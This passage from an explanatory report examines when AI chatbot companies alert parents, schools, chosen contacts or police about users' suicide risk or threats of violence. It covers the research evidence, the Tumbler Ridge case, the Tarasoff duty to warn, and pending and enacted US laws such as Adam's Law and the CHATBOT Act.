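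In *A Prospective Study Examining the Consequences of Family Rejection*, Xu, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by surveying 285 LGBTQ teenagers twice, several months apart. Teenagers who reported more rejection in the first survey were more depressed and less hopeful in the second, even allowing for how they had felt at the start. But Xu and colleagues also cite research in which most families were ambivalent or still learning about their child's identity. A system that sends an alert usually can't identify which kind of family will read it.

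Loving parents can also respond badly when they learn of self-harm. Brausch and colleagues report that adolescents often describe their parents' reactions as either dismissive or excessive. In *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure*, mothers tended to respond with anxiety and criticism. A few fathers were gentler, but too few to show a meaningful difference. In *Psychological experiences of parents of adolescent patients with non-suicidal self-injury*, most of the parents had scolded, neglected or misunderstood their children, though some became more supportive once they saw how serious the problem was.

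A frightened parent might also confiscate the phone, which a teenager uses to reach her friends, who are often the only people she has told. Taking it seems reasonable if a chatbot was part of the problem, but if Dana loses her phone after Wednesday night, she will be cut off from the friends she has left and may conclude that telling the truth was a mistake.

Some parents need an alert because they have already missed a warning. In a study cited by Brausch and colleagues, 62.5% of adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt had tried to talk to their parents beforehand and felt unheard. Many parents later regretted not acting sooner. A parent who thought a daughter was being dramatic might take a message from a company more seriously.

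### An alert, a profile or advice

How Dana's mother responds to a report about that night probably depends on how much detail it gives. An alert with no details leaves her to ask Dana what happened, which is good if she asks kindly. But it may also tempt her to read Dana's messages, and she may imagine something much worse than what Dana wrote.

A written profile seems to answer a parent's questions. If it says that Dana is "increasingly hopeless" and "tends to withdraw from people", her mother may start the conversation looking for signs of both. Psychologists call this *anchoring*: people's judgements stay too close to the first estimate they hear, even after they learn more. Her mother might see withdrawal when Dana goes to her room after dinner to do homework, or when Dana says the profile is wrong.

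A specific alert is easier to correct than a general claim about someone's personality. If an alert came from Thursday's short story, Dana can show her mother the assignment. But she can't disprove "tends to withdraw from people" with any one piece of evidence, and after ten cheerful dinners her mother might only think she is hiding it well.

A teenager's denial is less reassuring than a parent would hope. Jones, Boyd and colleagues found that when parents reported that their child had thought of suicide, 48% of the adolescents denied it. Some of those parents may have been mistaken, but others were probably right. Suppose that 29% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example with 99% specificity, and that half of the teenagers in danger deny it when a parent asks. Of 100 teenagers whose parents get an alert, 71 truthfully say they are fine and about 15 say so falsely. After a denial,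 there is still about a 17% chance that the alert was correct, so a parent can't simply dismiss it, and a teenager who really is fine can't fully remove the doubt.

A report with advice can give the parent specific steps, such as asking directly about suicide, putting the medicines away, leaving the phone alone for now and calling a particular clinic in the morning. The counselling trials suggest that parents follow at least some of this kind of advice. In the screening programme described in *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*, a clinician first assessed each student whose answers suggested a risk of suicide. A social worker then contacted the parents, explained the results and recommended care that suited the student's symptoms and insurance. The parents could ask questions, which they can't do with a notification.

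The young person could also tell the parent or school themselves. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 how AI should help someone who is afraid to tell a friend or relative about a mental health problem. The participants wanted help working out what to say, rehearsing it, and finding material that would help the other person understand. Dana might use a chatbot this way to write three sentences to her mother. Her mother would then hear it in Dana's own words, but this depends on Dana being willing, and in an emergency there may not be time.

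### When the report goes to a school

A school counsellor may be the safest adult to tell when home is dangerous. But schools have to deal with many reports at once. In the Pennsylvania trial, the questionnaire flagged about 16% of students in the grades assigned to it, compared with 3% under the usual system. At those rates, a school of 1,000 would have 159 flagged students instead of 31. If each needed only an hour for a first talk and a call home, the 159 would take one counsellor about four weeks of full-time work. One school left the trial after one day of screening because of the demands on its staff.

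Those schools had trained teams with links to mental health agencies. Many schools that use monitoring software are less prepared, as the survey of their teachers found. A teacher who sees "frustrated" beside a pupil's name can offer help with chemistry, but may not know how to respond to "hopeless". The teacher could reasonably pass the report to someone else, who may then pass it on again.

Each of those people may also write it down. Sekhar and colleagues report that only about 15% of adolescents who score above the questionnaire's cutoff have major depression. If a school recorded all of them as depressed, it would be wrong about most of them. Even a correct label might be out of date by the time a new teacher reads it. A parent can see a child recover over the summer, but a teacher relying on the school's file won't know about it unless someone has updated the file.

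Families already seem to worry about who might find out. One parent in the study of adolescents who injured themselves had hidden a child's psychiatric hospital stay from the school, fearing that teachers and classmates would gossip. McCauley and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of LGBTQ students had not told an adult at school about harassment because they feared their parents would find out. If a chatbot reported to the school as well, these students would have one fewer place to ask for help. A school can also use a report in ways a counsellor wouldn't want, and some students have been outed or arrested after monitoring flagged them.

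### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured what happens to young people after a chatbot notifies a parent or a school. The tests of chatbots end too early to show this. Mock and colleagues took into account that the adults around a teenager may be unsafe, but their simulated conversations involved no parent. Common Sense Media's testers controlled the parents' accounts as well as the children's. The Florida counsellor described only one case involving an alert from Alongside, and it went well.

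Meta and OpenAI treat doubtful cases differently, and nobody knows which policy is better. A company could therefore ask families to join a trial when they link their accounts, and randomly assign how it responds to doubtful cases. In one group, the chatbot would encourage the teenager to tell someone and offer a hotline. In the second, the parent would get a brief alert. In the third, a trained person would also call the parent within the hour. The trial should exclude clear plans for suicide, because it would be wrong to withhold those alerts for an experiment.

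Researchers would interview the teenagers in private over the next six months, with a plan for anyone they found in danger. They would ask about self-harm, treatment and whether medicines were locked up, and also about punishment, violence and being outed. If 20% of one group harmed themselves again and 15% of another did, the study would need about 900 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

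That trial would miss teenagers who stop confiding because alerts exist. To include them, a company launching alerts in a new country could randomly choose which regions get the alerts first. Researchers could then compare hospital visits for self-harm among all teenagers in each region, whether or not they use the chatbot.

Researchers need to test profiles separately, and could start without real children. They could give teachers the same work and behaviour notes for an invented pupil, but show half the teachers a label such as "withdrawn" as well. They would then tell that half the label was a mistake and see whether their opinion of the pupil recovered.

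## When are police and other outsiders told?

An adult user can choose one person for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. OpenAI tells the police when it thinks a user may soon hurt someone else, which it did more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. Courts can also obtain people's chats. There is little sign so far that insurers or employers receive psychological profiles drawn from chats.

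### A contact chosen in advance

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is the adult version of the alert to parents. Anyone aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can name one adult, such as a friend or a sister. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do. It works only on personal accounts, not in the shared workspaces that companies and universities buy.

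Suppose Dana's uncle Paul, who is 41, names Dana's mother as his trusted contact. One night he tells ChatGPT that he has been thinking about how to kill himself. If the software detects a serious danger, ChatGPT tells Paul that it may notify his contact and suggests ways to start that conversation himself. Trained reviewers then read what he wrote. OpenAI tries to do this within an hour, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If the reviewers share the concern, Dana's mother gets a short message saying that Paul discussed suicide in a worrying way. She doesn't see the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises her to ask him plainly whether he is thinking of ending his life, and assures her that she isn't responsible for keeping him safe.

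Paul has more control than Dana would. Dana's alerts switch on automatically when she links her account to her mother's. Paul chose his sister as the recipient, and he hears about a possible alert before she does. That warning gives him a chance to ring her first, but it might also make him close the app. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing her as his contact at that point would stop the alert.

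Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, called an advance directive, in which they set out while well how they want to be treated in a crisis. The arrangement is meant for times when Paul may object, at one in the morning, to an alert he agreed to in January. But he might have named a wife he has since left, or a controlling partner might have pressed him to name her, so his earlier consent may not reflect what he wants. People with nobody to name can't use the feature, though they may need it most.

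### Calling the police or an ambulance

OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to oneself. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most serious cases are investigated further. If the company finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. The user need not have named a target, a weapon or a date.

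For suicide, the same policy describes hotlines and alerts to parents or chosen contacts, but not calls to the police. OpenAI was already declining to make such calls in 2025. But when it launched parental alerts, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

In July 2026, Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager may be about to die by suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals in the previous year. Meta doesn't report how many of those people were in danger or what happened when help arrived. People usually write posts for others to read, so someone who posts about suicide may be hoping someone will respond, but that may not be true of someone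 who types the same words to Meta AI.

The only figures on OpenAI's police referrals are just as limited. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company did not break them down by country, type of threat or result, or give an earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, police accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

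His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission matters a great deal, because a question like "And then what would he do?" could be about a plan or a film character, and the reply just before it would usually show which. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including the number of mistaken referrals.

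Police referrals can also go wrong in ways that alerts to parents can't. Futurism asked how OpenAI would find a user's exact location, and how it would stop someone from posing as another person and typing threats to get armed police sent to that person's house.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its software flagged conversations about gun violence, but it hadn't told the police.

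The Decoder reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed telling the police and that managers decided against it. The province of British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested that claim.

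OpenAI agrees that it considered a referral. Its head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not reporting the first account. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

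O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases, and that OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it reports them to police. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the June account. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact and to improve its detection of banned users who come back.

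However, O'Leary dates the looser criteria to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting. OpenAI had therefore probably changed its rules before the shooting. She doesn't mention anyone reviewing old bans. If someone had, the company might have reported Van Rootselaar in time.

British Columbia argues that one phone call to the police could have prevented the killings. It could have, though officers might also have visited, found nothing they could act on and left. A court judging whether OpenAI's decision not to call the police was unreasonable in June 2025 would want to know how many other accounts looked like the shooter's at the time. OpenAI could easily have reported ten such accounts, but if there were ten thousand, a rule that flagged hers would also have sent police to thousands of people who were never going to shoot anyone.

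### Would a therapist have had to warn someone?

The plaintiffs' case resembles one brought against a university's therapists half a century ago. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

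In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist can owe a duty to someone who isn't a patient. The duty has four parts:

- The therapist has a "special relationship" with the patient, which comes from treating them.
- The therapist decides that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should decide so by the standards of the profession.
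- The danger is to another person, whom the therapist can foresee as the victim.
- The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them, calling the police or doing something else.

Many American states require therapists to act, while others only permit it. California now limits liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 2016, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty to foreseeable victims, even if the patient never named them. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create any duty to warn.

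Even in California, the duty to warn doesn't cover suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court ruled that a psychiatrist did not have to warn the parents of a patient who later killed herself. A law that treated chatbot companies like Californian therapists would therefore not require the warning Adam Raine's parents wanted.

California's rule might not help the families in Tumbler Ridge. If Van Rootselaar described shootings in June 2025 without saying whom she meant to shoot, a California therapist who heard the same things might have had no duty to tell anyone. Washington's broader rule would help the families more.

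OpenAI rejects the comparison. In December 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, adding that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned.

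There is a good case that OpenAI isn't a therapist. It has hundreds of millions of users and doesn't examine or treat them. If a company could lose a lawsuit for missing a killer but not for causing a needless police visit, it would report far too many people. And if its liability depended on what it knew, it might decide to look less carefully.

There is also some evidence that the duty backfires among therapists. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they imposed a mandatory duty to warn, and estimated that homicides rose by about 5%. Patients may have stopped mentioning violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. States that adopt such laws may differ in other ways, which makes the estimate less reliable, but a duty to warn could backfire with chatbots too.

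Still, the main reason for Tarasoff's rule was that the therapist knew about a danger the victim didn't, and this can be true of a company too. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help to answer the charge that the chatbot encouraged her, but they are less helpful on the duty to warn because they suggest there were many warning signs.

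A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. It could require only a prompt report, and only once a company's own reviewers had concluded that a user was likely to attack someone. Companies would not have to guess about everyone else. But OpenAI says its reviewers reached no such conclusion in June 2025, in which case this duty would have made no difference in Tumbler Ridge. It might have if the province is right about what the reviewers recommended.

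### What happens after police arrive

A visit from the police can save someone who has already taken an overdose. It can also end in handcuffs, an unwanted hospital stay or, occasionally, a death. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had shown signs of mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database, though few of those encounters began as welfare checks.

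The best evidence on involuntary hospital stays comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where patients are assigned to doctors almost at random for assessment. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) compares patients seen by stricter and more lenient doctors. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would have sent home, being admitted roughly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months and the chance of being charged with a violent crime. The results don't cover people whom every doctor would admit, who may well benefit from a hospital stay. But many of the people a chatbot flags would be cases on which doctors would disagree.

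Forced treatment can also discourage people from speaking up again. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalized against their will, and most said the experience had damaged their trust. Some had become unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings.

Crisis lines have faced this choice for decades, and they seldom send help without consent. The American 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to emergency services, and some of those callers consent to this. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 calls to the line's predecessor from people in imminent danger. Counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of them.

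OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people based on its roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If it sent help at 988's rate of 2%, there would be 24,000 visits a week, more than Meta's referrals for a whole year. Crisis counsellors can also ask a caller to put pills in another room and stay on the line while the caller does it. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes its reviewers talking to users in this way before reporting them.

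### Courts, employers and insurers

Police and prosecutors are the best documented of the other recipients who want the chats for their own purposes. OpenAI (2026) says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The table combines OpenAI's report for late 2025 with its *Trust & transparency* page.

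| Government request | July–December 2025 | How many led to disclosure | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information, without the chats | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| The contents of chats | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Government requests to OpenAI for the contents of users' chats almost doubled in six months, but they remain rare for a service of this size. OpenAI now seems to contact the police about users more often than it receives these requests.

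Private parties in a lawsuit can get chats too. In a divorce, for example, a husband's lawyer could demand his wife's conversations about her drinking if they bear on custody. In November 2025, a judge in the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, although the users were not involved in the dispute.

The law protects chats less than it protects therapy. American courts generally can't make a psychotherapist reveal what a patient said in treatment, but no such privilege covers a chatbot. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can reveal of people's electronic messages, but it may not cover chatbot conversations either. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI relied partly on the act when it asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. On December 3, 2026,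 she ruled that the company hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

The judge ordered the parties to publish complaints and briefs that quote the chats, with weapons instructions and some names removed. The complete logs were still in dispute. Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, and the user in this case was dead. A living user who objected might have a stronger case. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (2026), by the lawyer Kyla Lee, therefore goes too far in concluding that companies can disclose chats at their sole discretion.

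Employers and universities can sometimes see chats because they own the account. OpenAI offers compliance tools that let companies with an enterprise workspace retrieve their employees' conversations. If a worker tells the office chatbot that she can't cope, her employer could read the message. These tools give employers transcripts, but no employer is known to have bought a psychological profile of an employee or job applicant from a chatbot company.

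Students have some reason to worry about what a university might do with such a profile. In 2022, students and alumni sued Yale, alleging that it pressured students with mental health problems to withdraw. Yale loosened its rules and settled the following year. The case didn't involve chatbots, but a student who knew about it might hesitate to tell a university's chatbot that she was suicidal.

Insurers are the most speculative recipients. Life and disability insurers in the United States can often consider an applicant's psychiatric history, so a profile describing an applicant as "increasingly hopeless" would be worth money to them. No chatbot company is known to sell them such profiles. An insurer contesting a disability claim could more plausibly ask a court for the claimant's chats and cite the cheerful ones as evidence against the claim.

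## What does the law require, allow and forbid?

No law appears to require a chatbot company to send anyone a psychological profile of a user, and few laws clearly forbid it. From July 2027, California will require companies to act when they find that a child is in imminent danger, but they can usually offer a crisis line instead of telling a parent. Bills in Congress would require more reports and give parents tools for analysing their children's chats. European law restricts profiles more tightly, though its ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces doesn't seem to cover typed conversations.

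### When must a company tell a parent?

The table compares four American measures on telling parents about a risk of suicide. Three of them have confusingly similar names.

| Measure | What triggers a notice | How soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act (House version) | Any conversation involving suicidal thoughts | Immediately | In committee since January 2026 |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | A minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide | "Without unreasonable delay" | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 |
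| CHATBOT Act (committee version) | A minor is suicidal or asks about suicide | As soon as feasible | Sent to the full Senate in August 2026 |
| Adam's Law (California) | A "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable, unless the company offers a crisis line instead | Signed; this duty starts on July 1, 2027 |

The House version of the CHAT Act would require companies to link every minor's account to a verified parent's account, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Companies would also have to notify the parent immediately of any interaction involving suicidal thoughts. That would leave a reviewer little time to notice when the interaction is about a short story a student is writing for homework.

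In July 2026, U.S. Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced a successor, the *CHAT Act 2.0*. It requires reporting "without unreasonable delay", which probably allows time for a person to read the conversation first. But the reporting requirement is still very broad, because the bill sets no threshold for how serious the danger must be. A company would have to report a girl who mentions that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself, as well as one who has chosen a date to do it. The bill also makes no exception for a child whose parent is violent.

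A companion chatbot would have to refer Dana to the 988 crisis line, but the bill would forbid it to provide "crisis counseling or de-escalation services". The ban is meant to stop an untested chatbot from acting as a therapist. Depending on how regulators interpret it, though, the ban might also prevent the chatbot from asking whether she is safe, and her answer could show whether her mother needs to know.

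Senator Kim's office quotes Husted as saying the bill would "keep parents informed", but it may do this less well than he hopes. Dana could enter a friend's address in place of her mother's, because she could supply the contact details herself and the bill doesn't require the company to check them. The bill is also limited to chatbots that exist mainly for education or for companionship and emotional support. ChatGPT, the chatbot Adam Raine used, has no single main purpose, so a court might decide that the bill doesn't apply to it.

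### Adam's Law

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to refer users of any age to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require them to tell a parent. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying users.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, or SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which California defines by what they can do. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too (*Adam's Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties start six months later.

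GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the statute. If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- Notify the parent, if the child has a linked account and the notice doesn't risk serious harm to the child. The company must also tell the child that it is doing this.
- Give the child a direct way to reach 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

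The Raines asked a court to make reporting to parents mandatory, but Adam's Law does not require it. A company that let Dana reach a crisis counsellor with one tap would have complied, even if her mother never heard about it. The duty begins only once the company itself has determined that a threat exists, so a company with poor detection would rarely have to act.

The exception for dangerous homes is an advantage over the CHAT Act 2.0. It can protect a girl who has told the chatbot that her father hits her, but if she has written only that she wants to die, the company has no reason to apply it. Telling the child about the notice should also help. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention such a message for teenagers, so OpenAI may have to add one.

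A second duty applies if a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves. The company must then notify a parent if it can and hasn't already. This clause doesn't mention linked accounts, include a crisis line as an alternative or repeat the exception for dangerous homes, so, read literally, it could require a company to contact a parent who drove the child to self-harm.

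In these cases, and whenever it has notified a parent of a threat, the company must also keep any conversation that shows serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. It can't delete the child's account during that time. These records would help a family like the Raines find out what happened, but the company must keep a teenager's painful conversations even if she recovers and wants them deleted.

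Under an earlier draft of the bill, parents would have received far more reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a version that required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a "covered harm", which included severe emotional harm and financial harm. To comply, companies would have had to judge children's emotional states in much less urgent cases, where chatbots are least reliable.

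The draft's supporters, including Mothers Against Media Addiction, told the committee it contained essential protections for children. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall too heavily on startups. These objections were mostly about compliance costs, so they don't help much in deciding whether a parent should get an alert.

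### How many other states require notice to parents?

Many states are writing rules for chatbots, but the duty these rules share is to refer users to a crisis service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, but it names only eleven, including California, which passed SB 243 in 2025.

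All of these laws require companies to try to refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this requirement to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders. MultiState doesn't list notice to parents among the laws' main requirements or count how many states require it. Its figures predate Adam's Law and the law New York enacted in October.

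Referring a user to a hotline avoids most of the problems with reporting. A false alarm takes only a few seconds of the user's time, nobody gets outed, and a teenager has no new reason to keep quiet. But the teenager still has to make the call. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help, but his parents still didn't know that he needed it.

### A right to analyse a child's chats

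The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) comes closest of all the American measures to requiring psychological profiles. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it on April 28. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls. A teenager would need a parent's verified consent, and the company would also have to offer that parent a family account.

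The parent could then see a full record of the child's conversations. The company would also have to provide features that let the parent "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what the record contains. Dana's mother could see far more than OpenAI or Meta shows parents now.

An AI summary would probably satisfy this requirement, as long as the parent could also read the full record, because the bill doesn't specify what the features must be. A search box might not be enough for a parent facing thousands of messages, since "at scale" suggests that software should help with the reading. A list of topics like Meta's, a chart of late-night use or a written profile could plausibly count. A written summary may be the easiest to build for a company that already runs a language model.

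So the bill doesn't require a company to infer that Dana is "increasingly hopeless", but it doesn't forbid it either. Its section on family accounts sets no accuracy standard for what the software reports to parents. With the full record, Dana's mother could at least check a doubtful sentence against what Dana wrote, but Dana would lose nearly all of her privacy.

The same section makes companies explain the settings to parents. It doesn't expressly make them tell a teenager when a parent is reading.

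The bill covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it might not apply to Meta AI inside Instagram, though it would apply to a separate Meta AI app. It also exempts products that mainly teach a skill or subject, probably including SchoolAI.

The CHATBOT Act's sponsors argue that parents, "not Big Tech", should be in charge of how children use chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Counseling Association and the American Federation of Teachers among the bill's supporters. AASA, the school superintendents' association, generally supports the bill too but is waiting for a full Senate vote before endorsing it, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

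EFF opposes the bill. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate. EFF argues that it would treat a high school senior much like an elementary school child. It points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia. It also warns that a store of teenagers' conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and opposing lawyers in lawsuits.

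Supporters can point out that a teenager's parent may consent to the chatbot and decline the family account, but every such parent would get the offer while deciding whether to allow the chatbot at all, and many would probably accept. The warning about stored conversations is strongest for services that now keep little. ChatGPT already saves most users' chats, so the main change there would be that a parent, or anyone with the parent's password, could read them.

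The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* also raises a constitutional objection. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, and Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the bill as an early test of whether Congress can do better. Requiring a parent's consent before a teenager can use a chatbot at all looks more vulnerable to this objection than requiring that parents be offered a tool.

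The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version without opposition on August 5, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate. The amendments added a duty to report, which the sponsors describe in different ways. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz says companies would notify the parents of suicidal minors who have family accounts. Senator John Curtis's office says companies would have to notify a parent if a minor "asks about committing suicide". Under that broader description, a pupil researching suicide for a health class could trigger an alert.

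If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its current term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

As introduced, the CHATBOT Act would direct the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, to report on how well the bill's family account settings work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *CHATBOT Act*. That report could eventually provide some evidence about whether parental controls help.

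### Limits on what a chatbot remembers

To build a profile over time, a chatbot has to remember earlier conversations, and several measures restrict that memory. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones unless a parent changes the setting. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may store old chats for the teenager to reopen, but only if it doesn't use them to "construct durable profiles". This condition is the closest the law comes to a rule against psychological profiles.

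The limit has two large exceptions. A parent can turn memory on, and the limit doesn't cover information that a company needs to keep a child safe. So OpenAI could probably keep using its safety summaries, which record earlier signs of danger. A company might also try to use the safety exception to justify a much fuller profile, since almost anything about a teenager's mood could be relevant to her safety.

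Other parts of the statute would make a fuller profile risky. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. They may share a child's information only for a few purposes, such as providing a service the child asked for or protecting users. Dana is unlikely to have asked for a weekly account of her moods. But the law also allows "transparency tools" for parents without defining them, so a company could argue that the account is one. Sending it to her school would be harder to defend.

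The parental controls the law does require mostly cover time and access. By default, a child can use a chatbot for no more than an hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications off. Parents can change these settings and block access for children under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the limits stay fixed. A teenager who wants more than two hours a day, or a chatbot that remembers her, therefore has a reason to link her account to a parent's, which would also make it possible for the parent to receive alerts about her.

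The CHAT Act 2.0 would go further by forbidding companion chatbots to remember anything from a minor's previous conversations, except what a company needs to comply with the bill. It would also ban advertising to minors based on their "inferred emotional state". Companies would need a parent's verified consent to share a minor's data with outsiders, but not the minor's consent, so Dana's mother could let a school see Dana's data even if Dana objected.

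The Senate Commerce Committee approved Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act on the same day as the CHATBOT Act. The bill would limit how long a chatbot can keep and use what it learns from a minor. The privacy group EPIC supports it but notes that the committee weakened it, partly by removing people's right to sue (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026).

Limits on memory make it harder for a system to detect that someone is getting worse. A chatbot that kept nothing between conversations couldn't have detected the rise in Adam Raine's flagged messages. But memory limits also reduce the damage from an early mistake. A company could keep a separate count of serious warnings without letting the chatbot retain everything else, and the safety exception in Adam's Law seems to allow roughly that.

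### COPPA, FERPA and HIPAA

The main American privacy laws are older than chatbots, and all of them would leave Dana's private account largely uncovered.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, so it doesn't protect Dana, who is 15. Parents of children under 13 also have a right to review what a company has collected from their child and have it deleted. It is less clear that they could demand to see a profile, because the company inferred it rather than collecting it from the child.

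EFF argues that the CHATBOT Act would turn COPPA, a law meant to reduce the data that companies hold on children, into a model for collecting more. This is a little unfair to the bill, since COPPA has always let parents see their children's data. But a 17-year-old has a much stronger claim to privacy from her parents than an 8-year-old does.

FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, covers records that a school, or a company acting for it, keeps about pupils. A SchoolAI card that calls a pupil "frustrated" would probably count if either keeps it. The pupil's parents could then ask to see the card and to have it corrected if it is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refused to correct it, they could ask for a hearing, and if they lost, they could add a statement to the file. The pupil gets these rights herself only when she turns 18 or starts college.

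FERPA does less to control who else sees the card. A school can show it without consent to staff who have a legitimate educational interest and, in a health or safety emergency, to outsiders such as the police. Schools argue that they couldn't protect a suicidal pupil if they had to wait for consent. If a school applies the emergency exception too broadly, families can't sue under FERPA and can only complain to the federal Education Department.

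The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment may also apply. In programmes that the Education Department funds, schools need a parent's written consent before they can require a pupil to take part in a survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals psychological problems. Congress had questionnaires in mind, but a required classroom chatbot that infers a pupil's state of mind from her chemistry questions might also count as an "analysis". It is unclear whether a court would agree.

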